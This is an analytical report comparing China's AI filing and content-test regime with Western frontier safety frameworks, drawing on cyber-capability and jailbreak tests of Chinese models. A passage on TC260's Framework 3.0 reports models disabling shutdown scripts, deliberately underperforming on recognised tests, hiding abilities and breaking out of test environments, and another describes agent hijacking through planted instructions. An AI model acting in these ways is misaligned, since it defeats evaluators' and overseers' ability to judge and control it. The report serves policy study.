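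The standard's limits on illegal content in training data could reduce a model's abilities as well as its bad answers. If developers treat weapons instructions as illegal content and filter them out, the model may never learn them, in which case removing its safeguards would not reveal them. But the pass marks allow some of this material to remain, and two per cent of a ten-trillion-word training set is 200 billion words. Much of the knowledge behind a biological weapon also comes from legitimate science, which a filter for illegal content is not meant to remove.

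### What happened to the frontier risks

Chinese standard-setters had already written about these dangers when they drafted the national standard. The standard builds on a 2024 technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The fourth chapter of TC260-003 told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

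The assessment in the same document covered only chapters five to eight. For each provision in those chapters, the developer had to record whether the service conformed and supply evidence, and at least three people in positions of responsibility normally had to sign the report. The passage on weapons was outside those chapters, so a developer could have ignored it and still submitted a complete, signed report.

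The May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped the passage, as Bit Wise noted at the time, and the final version did not restore it. The assessment had never checked compliance with this instruction, so deleting it had little effect on the tests. But the deletion did remove text that an official could have cited when asking a developer about weapons.

Meanwhile, TC260 was discussing the same risks at greater length in its separate AI Safety Governance Frameworks. It has published one every September since 2024. The first already considered the possibility of AI becoming autonomous and trying to seize control from humans, according to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024).

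Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2025, went further than the earlier version. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in it about loss of control and abuse of open-source models. The framework also addressed the risk that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and recommended keeping such material out of training data. It introduced five grades of risk, and national standards were expected to follow from it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

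TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September 2026. Its preface describes AI moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and raises the possibility that systems which improve themselves could develop faster than people can anticipate or control. The list of risks includes several that bear directly on whether an assessment can catch a dangerous capability:

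- **Deceiving testers.** A model may hide its real abilities from evaluators, obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, or get round its safeguards. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and of others that deliberately did worse after recognising a test.
- **Breaking out of tests.** In some reported cases, models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment and broke into real systems outside it. The description closely resembles the Hugging Face attack, although TC260 does not name it there.
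- **Cyberattacks.** An attacker with little skill could direct a complex attack in ordinary language. An agent might also start an attack by itself while pursuing a legitimate task.
- **Open-source models.** Users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer has no way to repair every copy.

These are serious and up-to-date descriptions, and they undercut the committee's own standard, which relies on a bank of questions and a refusal rate.

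### Does the framework bind anyone who files?

Framework 3.0 does not bind companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it "not mandatory" but a benchmark that regulators may follow (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). The self-assessment standard does not cite any version of the framework, and a filer can meet all of the standard's requirements without reporting on anything in the list above.

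The framework may still matter because the CAC is closely involved in it. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, with help from one of the CAC's technical centres. After version 2.0, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the CAC uses these yearly updates to keep its influence without issuing new binding rules. The CAC has also added checks to the filing before without writing them into law, so it could start asking about cyberattacks at any time, and outsiders might not find out for months.

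The formal route is slow. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) noted that TC260's framework called for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks. Version 3.0 still lists such guidelines as something to study. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who told its first meeting to anticipate frontier risks. TC260's priorities for the year, as listed in the research organisation Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, include agent safety, safety guardrails and grading applications by risk. These could all lead to better tests, but none is a standard for measuring how much a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks.

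Chinese institutions also disagree about how urgent the subject is. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank took loss of control seriously but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, AI Safety in China had run a headline about the country's AI regulator flagging loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

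### Two benchmarks outside the filing

Some state-backed testers have begun designing broader assessments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026. The original covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. The new version adds a "frontier safety" category for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds categories for agents and for industries such as energy and finance.

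On paper, this covers much of what the self-assessment leaves out. But CAICT has not always tested everything in its design. According to AI Safety in China, the results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new version. CAICT has also tended to publish results without naming the models, which can show that a problem is common but doesn't help the public avoid a particular model. The filing standard does not require developers to take CAICT's tests.

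The industry ministry is building a second benchmark through another of its institutes, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the institute began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 because it considered existing frameworks inadequate. The plan covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will use automated stress tests and try to "jailbreak" models with prompts written to get round their safeguards.

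Jailbreak tests would improve on a bank of plain questions because they show how easily a model's refusals can be bypassed. But the benchmark is due to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard, and the institute building it helped draft that standard. If the lists are the same, the benchmark will test a model's safeguards much more rigorously, but for largely the same forbidden content.

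## What has the Chinese regime caught, and what has it let through?

Chinese regulators have removed millions of posts and acted against thousands of AI products over problems such as prohibited content and missing labels or paperwork. There seems to be no public case in which a filing revealed that a model could help with weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or escape human control. Chinese models with worrying cyber abilities still reach the public. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that one of them, Kimi K3, could sometimes attack a simulated company network from start to finish, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

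The lack of a published case is only weak evidence that officials have never found a dangerous capability. The latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China lists 133 generative services that completed the filing in September and October 2026. Like earlier notices, it leaves out refusals, so a model that officials turned down because it could design a pathogen would not appear. Officials might also have good reason to keep such a case secret, since attackers could learn from an announcement which developer to steal from. A local office could have reported a case that nobody outside the province noticed.

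What officials do announce still gives some idea of what they look for.

### What enforcement has removed

The CAC ran national campaigns against AI misuse in 2025 and 2026. Jiang (2025), in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, gives the first campaign's results up to June 2025. For the 2026 campaign, 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) gives figures for the opening phase, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives them for the follow-up. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) describes a separate action over missing labels.

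| Action | Main targets | AI products, websites and apps | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign, to 20 June | Misuse of AI, such as deepfakes | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| Labelling action, February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content that deceived the public | Not given | Over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| 2026 campaign, first phase | Unfiled models, weak filtering, poisoned training data, missing labels | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
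| 2026 campaign, second phase, to 2 September | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors | Over 2,400 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |

The first phase of the 2026 campaign is the most relevant to filing, because its targets included developers that had not filed their models. The CAC didn't break down the 14,000 products by offence, so outsiders can't tell how many were unfiled services and how many had only left off a label. Even so, 14,000 is more than six times the roughly 2,200 services and apps that had completed filing or registration by the end of October. Some of the 14,000 were probably small agents that users had built on someone else's platform and that needed no filing of their own. But a good deal of AI in China seems to reach the public without the CAC seeing it first.

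Enforcement may also depend on how hard each local office works. According to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025), Shanghai officials targeted six kinds of violation, including tools that undress people in photographs, cloned faces and voices, and unregistered AI services. By mid-June 2025 they had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents. If the city and the CAC count in the same way, Shanghai accounted for over three-quarters of the posts and products in the national totals.

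Two cases from September 2026 show what happens to a service that skips its assessment. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes a company in Sichuan that offered AI chat and image generation through a small app inside WeChat, China's main messaging service. It had not labelled the output or carried out the required security assessment, and officials ordered the app offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to several large models, also without an assessment. Officials gave it a warning and told it to correct the problem. (The other eight cases in the same announcement were about hacked websites, leaked data and misused personal information.)

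In both cases, officials did not report what the models could do. A website relaying questions to Heron, the hypothetical programming assistant that can attack water plants, would have broken the same rule as one relaying them to a harmless chatbot, and would presumably have received the same warning. Officials also found both services after launch, when a dangerous one could already have done damage.

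Penalties for platforms are mild too. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that three platforms faced measures such as inquiries, correction orders and warnings. The 2026 campaign's other targets, which suggest the regulator's priorities, included distorted versions of classic literature and low-grade AI content that officials call "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

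### What the police found in services that had filed

The best official evidence about the quality of the filing comes from police inspections in 2026 of models and services that had already completed the filing or registration. The Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau summarised the findings on 6 December in a statement carried by National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). Police found that most operators still put their protective effort into getting the model to "say fewer wrong things" and had no verifiable control over how people used the output or where the data went.

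The bureau said that in the most common kind of false compliance, companies buy security equipment they don't use and announce management rules they don't follow. It also reminded companies that filing is "an entry procedure, not proof of safety".

The statement gives no count of inspections and names no company, so it is hard to judge how bad the problems were. The police may also have an interest in finding fault, since their inspections matter more if the CAC's filing is not enough. Still, the complaint about wrong words is unsurprising, because the procedure's main test scores a model's answers and companies have built for that test.

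Some of the bureau's advice would help against dangerous capabilities. It told operators to identify the intent behind high-risk requests and check the purpose of sensitive ones. This would work better for Heron than blocking keywords, because Heron's dangerous answers can look like ordinary code. The bureau also insisted that an app calling a filed model must complete its own registration and security assessment. If local offices enforced this, they could notice when an app gives a filed model dangerous new tools.

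The closest thing to a dangerous-capability find in the campaign notices involves MiniMax, a Chinese developer. 新华网 reports that the CAC listed the company as a good example for promptly spotting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with AI. This is useful work, but MiniMax caught people misusing AI that was already available. The CAC did not report whether anyone had measured how well the company's models write viruses, or whether the monitoring had anything to do with the filing.

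### What outsiders found in Chinese models

Chinese rules do not require regular red teaming of frontier models. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has helped shape China's AI rules, told an interviewer that the system depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Several outside organisations have run the kinds of tests the filing leaves out.

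Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is the clearest case. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, examined it jointly in July 2026. They put the model in a simulated company network of about 20 machines (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

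The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it access. A real network would often be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no active defenders and had a route deliberately built in for the attacker. K3 was well behind the best American models, which reached step 28.5 on average.

A second test used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model had to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and more powerful exploits earned more points. K3 scored 32%. It never achieved the most serious result, letting an attacker run any code they like on the target, while the strongest models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

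The most capable open-weight model before K3 was probably GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released only four months earlier. Z.ai had published its own test results for coding but none for cyber capabilities or safeguards.

More dangerous abilities than these were already available in four publicly released closed models, which had completed the simulated network attack. But a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can block a customer who misuses it, while Moonshot cannot block someone who has downloaded K3.

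K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting exploits or attacks in the tests. GLM-5.2 did better on obviously malicious requests. CAISI gave it 30, involving aims such as sabotage or evading security software, and it refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks without the malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

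Earlier DeepSeek models were much easier to trick. In September 2025, CAISI reported that when testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure of three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment.

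Poor safeguards are a problem in some American models as well as Chinese ones. Concordia AI, a Chinese research organisation, compared models from 15 developers worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, covering cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Only the Claude and GPT families, both American, consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, but Grok, also American, showed a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk.

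Concordia AI also found some improvement among Chinese models. Its cyber, biological and chemical risk scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell. But its biological risk score for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply. All of these companies work under the same filing rules, so the rules alone can't explain why the scores moved in different directions.

China's state-backed testers have also found problems. In July 2025 CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, rated the safety of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It judged two to be high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". In a November 2025 report on its tests, CAICT also warned about reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, according to ChinAI. One Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attacks designed to draw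 out bad answers. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group found sensitive material in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 produced. They called this a new content risk, so their concern was still partly about what the model writes.

### Did these models get past the filing?

A bad result in an outside test does not prove that the filing missed something, because the filing covers a service, and a company can add filters to its service that do not come with the downloadable weights. None of the outside testers clearly reported testing the service that Chinese users use.

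| Test | What it measured | What the testers used |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek, 2025 | Capability and safeguards | Not specified in the announcement |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, 2026 | Capability and safeguards | Downloaded weights on CAISI's own servers |
| UK AISI / CAISI on Kimi K3, 2026 | Cyber capability, with a finding on safeguards | A hosted version, before the planned release of the weights |
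| Concordia AI, 2025 | Capability and safeguards | Not specified in its summary |
| CAICT on coding models, 2025 | Mainly safeguards and safe behaviour | Not specified in ChinAI's account |

CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their public versions have, but tested GLM-5.2 without any, because the downloaded model comes without them. The comparison is fair for someone who runs the model privately, but it may well be unfair to Z.ai's own chatbot, which could block requests that the bare model answers. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results.

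The capability results are harder to dismiss, because a filter does not change what the underlying model can do. If CAC officials had tested the same version of K3 with tools and a simulated network during the filing, they would probably have seen roughly what the British and Americans saw. The public record does not show whether officials tested K3 at all or relied on an earlier model's filing.

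So the regime probably failed to catch K3's capability before release. Outsiders measured the capability within a week of launch, and no Chinese authority appears to have announced it. The failure isn't proven, because officials might have known about the capability and decided that the risk was acceptable.

National interests could have biased the results. CAISI's job includes assessing "adversary" AI, and when it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who oversees the agency, said that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI therefore has a reason to make Chinese models look weak and unsafe. But its GLM-5.2 report is more even-handed than that. It found that the model resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that its own set-up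 was not understating the model's abilities.

Chinese testers have different incentives. CAICT needs companies to volunteer for its tests, which may be why it rarely names the bad performers. Concordia AI, which is based in China, gave its best safety marks to two American model families, so national loyalty does not seem to have driven its results. Concordia AI and CAISI both found weak jailbreak resistance, which makes that finding more credible than it would be from CAISI's figures alone.

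### Do content controls also stop attackers?

Mandatory content controls might incidentally help prevent catastrophic misuse. To make a model refuse political questions, a developer has to build refusal training, filters and monitoring, and it can use the same tools against someone who wants help making a virus. The filing requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, which gives every developer a reason to make these tools work well.

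GLM-5.2's refusals are consistent with such a benefit. It refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. According to the CAC's account of the 2026 campaign, Z.ai had also built a system to catch users who reverse their apparent intent over several turns, a common way to get around a refusal.

But no one has shown that the filing caused these refusals. American developers don't have to make such a filing, yet their models refused more biology questions. DeepSeek operates under the Chinese rules, and a simple jailbreak still worked on its models. A better test would compare the same company's models before and after a rule change, or its Chinese service with its overseas one.

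GLM-5.2's refusals also fit the limits of a content test. The model refused requests that sounded malicious but complied when the same kind of work looked like ordinary engineering. A capable attacker would leave out the malicious wording, so the refusals probably stop mostly careless or unskilled users. That is still useful, because there are many more of them than capable attackers.

Monitoring may help more than refusals do. Chinese internet users face several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so the authorities could often trace someone who used a domestic chatbot to plan an attack. Those controls were built for political reasons and are open to serious objections. They also cover only the hosted service. Someone abroad who downloads the model's weights gets its trained-in refusals, which can be removed, but none of the filters, identity checks or logs.

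### What Beijing's tolerance of open weights implies

China's government has legal and other means to stop its companies from publishing model weights, but it has not done so. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, concludes that officials judged the risk of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 openly to be tolerable. He doesn't take this as indifference to danger. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both open source and better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government has not yet settled the balance between them.

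He sees considerable benefits for Beijing in the meantime. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, helped start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut expensive American rivals. On the other side, he goes through the dangers that might change officials' minds:

- **Dissent.** He considers this an unlikely trigger, because the state already controls the platforms through which a dissident would have to reach people. The best models also need hardware that can cost millions of dollars.
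- **Cyberattacks.** These could tip the balance, but Chinese systems were vulnerable before AI. A new model adds to the threat only if an attacker also has the skill, computing power and motive to use it.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A demonstration that a model can help make one might lead to new controls. Officials could still prefer to filter training data or demand better refusals over banning open releases.
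- **Unforeseen dangers.** Chinese developers trail the leading American ones, by about six months on the estimate Webster cites. Officials may expect American companies to run into trouble first and give China time to react.

The last point could explain much about the filing, because a government that expects early warning from abroad has less need to search for dangerous capabilities at home. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary with the model and the measure. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, but GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were only about four months behind an American equivalent.

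Relying on American companies to discover dangerous abilities first is risky, even if Chinese models lag further behind American ones. An American company that discovers a dangerous ability can restrict the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, which found long-standing flaws in widely used software. But if a Chinese company has already published the weights of an equally capable model, nobody can recall them. The American discovery is a useful warning only if officials connect it to the next Chinese model before its release, which requires someone to measure what that model can do.

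Webster's inference is weak here because officials would have allowed K3's release if they had measured its abilities and accepted the risk, but also if they had never measured them. Allowing the release reflects a judgement about risk only if the officials knew what K3 could do.

Chinese officials could have seen test results for K3, because UK AISI and CAISI published theirs on 23 July, four days before the deadline for the planned release of the weights. An official who read the results would have known that K3 could attack a weakly defended network and that its safeguards did not prevent this. The open release went ahead. This makes Webster's interpretation more plausible for K3 than for a model with no public test results. But the information would have come from foreign governments rather than from the Chinese filing.

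Companies can also hold weights back on their own, as Z.ai did when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Webster expects commercial motives to matter too. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers, probably to sell cloud services, then published weights again with Qwen 3.8.

### A failure, or a different job?

A critic could say that the Chinese regime has failed. It is the only compulsory check that most Chinese models face before public release, and it can stop a launch, but there is no published case of it catching a dangerous capability. Models that can attack networks have been released under it.

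A defender would answer that the CAC's aim was to control what chatbots tell the Chinese public, not to find dangerous capabilities. There is some evidence that it achieves that aim. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, though training data could account for part of the difference. But the same models complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak, which suggests that developers work hardest on what officials check.

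The defender has the better explanation of the record. A test of 31 content risks was unlikely to show that a model can break into a network, and the campaigns targeted the offences they were meant to target. But the regime is less successful at its own aims than the approval lists suggest. Police found filed services with security equipment that nobody used, and the CAC dealt with 14,000 offending AI products in a few months.

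The defence that the test was designed for something else also gets weaker with time. It was reasonable in 2023, when the CAC was writing rules for chatbots that could do little more than hold a conversation. By September 2026, a committee working under the CAC's guidance had described models that deceive their testers and break into real systems. A regulator that knows about a danger and already has the power to delay a launch can't rely on that defence indefinitely.

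The filing is mainly a content test, so better testers or more honest developers would only produce cleaner answers. To catch dangerous capabilities, the CAC would have to add a different kind of test. It could start with something like the simulated network that K3 attacked. Running such a test requires no new theory of AI risk, and outsiders did it in only days.

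## How do Western safety frameworks turn a company's own tests into release decisions?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their most advanced models for a short list of dangerous capabilities and compare the results with thresholds they wrote themselves. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards, and senior people decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. The tests cover much of what China's filing leaves out, including help with biological weapons, but no regulator has to approve the result. California and the European Union now require large developers to document their tests, and the EU can also order a dangerous model off its market.

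### From a list of risks to a release

The three companies follow much the same procedure but use different terms for it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, applies to Google DeepMind's models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties. It supplements the older Preparedness Framework, which sets out OpenAI's own approach to severe risks.

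The companies first decide which risks to look for. Google and OpenAI list cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and models that escape human control or speed up AI research. Anthropic has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, so the hypothetical Heron might not reach any threshold in Anthropic's main policy. Anthropic has still restricted a model because of its cyber abilities, and it deals with legal definitions of catastrophic risk in a separate document.

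A threshold usually describes what a model would enable someone to do. Google's staff identify plausible routes from a model to severe harm, then look for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to make those routes possible. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each risk except harmful manipulation, for which it is still working out an approach. For cyber risk, a tier 1 model gives limited help, mostly with known methods. A tier 2 model can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automatically find and exploit valuable flaws. A tier 3 model can do this against many well-defended critical systems without human help. Heron would be in at least tier 2.

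Google fully assesses a new model before its first external release, although it may skip this for small, low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. For later versions, staff first check whether the model has improved enough to need another assessment. The main tests follow specific attack scenarios, and testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that a real attacker would use. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

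Most tests are proxies, because testers can't let a model help build a real weapon to see whether it works. If a model does badly on a virology exam despite good elicitation, it probably can't guide a beginner through the laboratory work. A high score is harder to interpret, because passing an exam is easier than growing a virus. OpenAI therefore also considers slower evidence, such as expert red teaming, before making an overall judgement. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because staff could not rule out that it was.

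If the model has reached a threshold, the company adds safeguards against misuse and protects the weights from theft. It then assesses the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For the most serious thresholds, Google also requires a *safety case*, a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model while its residual risk is too high.

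Finally, the company publishes some of its reasoning, usually in a system card. Anthropic also publishes a broader report on all its models every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) based its argument about misaligned models on eight main claims. The first was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also listed limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers can dispute a particular claim in such an argument more easily than they can dispute a bare statement that a model is safe.

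### Biological weapons under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's lower biological threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who might number only a few hundred.

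Anthropic's policy doesn't name any biology tests or set a passing score. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024 because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. This lets testers drop outdated tests, but it also lets the company choose its evidence after seeing how the model performs. The Risk Reports partly address this problem because they must include the test results, and Anthropic must disclose any redactions.

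Anthropic began with tests it could run quickly. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models eventually passed most of them, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Given this uncertainty, Anthropic chose to treat its models as possibly dangerous, and in May 2025 it turned on a set of protections called ASL-3 for the relevant models.

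The main protection is a pair of AI classifiers. One checks the user's request for dangerous content, and the other checks the model's answer. In the design Anthropic described in 2024, the second classifier updates its score as the model writes, so it can catch a dangerous answer before the model finishes. A slower system looks for misuse in past conversations, using a cheap model to scan them and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and can exempt vetted users, such as biologists, from some filters.

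These measures are meant to support a strong argument that neither ordinary access to the model nor theft of its weights makes individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the *Responsible Scaling Officer*, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do with the models. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that elects board members. A model can launch between reports, but if it is significantly more capable than those already assessed, Anthropic has to publish an analysis of its risks.

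For models that reach the higher threshold, Anthropic promises less protection than it thinks the industry needs. It recommends that developers secure such models against even well-resourced attackers, at roughly level 4 of a five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to share the most worrying threats with policymakers. Anthropic says it can't commit to the full recommendations by itself. So even if a test correctly showed that a model had reached the higher threshold, the company could follow its policy fully and still provide less protection than it considers necessary.

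### Why thresholds proved hard to interpret

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that reaching a threshold would be a clear event that it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. But in February 2026, it reported that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", where they had approached a threshold but nobody could confidently say whether they had crossed it.

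Anthropic blamed the immature science of model evaluation. In biology, for example, models became too capable for quick tests to give clear evidence. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but those results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A cautious company can respond to this uncertainty by adding safeguards early, as Anthropic did, but Anthropic's own doubts weakened its case for asking others to do the same. The uncertainty would do more harm under a rule that let a company continue until someone proved that its model had crossed the threshold, because the proof might come a year late or never.

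Automated research was even harder to judge. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

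In August, Anthropic judged that progress had accelerated by less than the threshold factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used extensive private data from the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Measures of research progress are probably too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

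On 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic tentatively judged that the model had not met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

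A company that uses forecasts can act before the faster progress shows up in test scores. But Anthropic kept some of the relevant forecasts confidential because they might help competitors, so outsiders can't check them.

Even after meeting this threshold, Anthropic doesn't have to stop development. The policy requires a delay only in certain competitive situations. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, more thorough alignment tests, and public reports that outsiders review.

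Anthropic has since voluntarily gone further. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is experimental and short, but it leaves some time for checks before internal use.

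### Where the three frameworks differ

All three companies have a threshold for AI models that give weapons help to people who aren't leading experts, but they word it differently and measure the help against different baselines.

| Company | Threshold for help with weapons | Compared with | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | Not stated | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
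| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to increase the expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI | An unnamed "governance function" |

OpenAI and Google compare their models with a world before modern chatbots. If testers instead compared each new model with the best chatbot already on the market, every model might add only a little, and the industry could reach a very dangerous level without any company recording a large step.

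**Early warnings.** Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical ones, in case a model crosses a critical threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff analyse the risk and prepare a response. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold instead. Moving it is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but a company in a hurry could also do so to avoid dealing with an inconvenient warning. Google also has lower "tracked" levels for capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. Anthropic has no formal alert level just below its biological thresholds, so it depends more on its staff to act while the evidence is still unclear.

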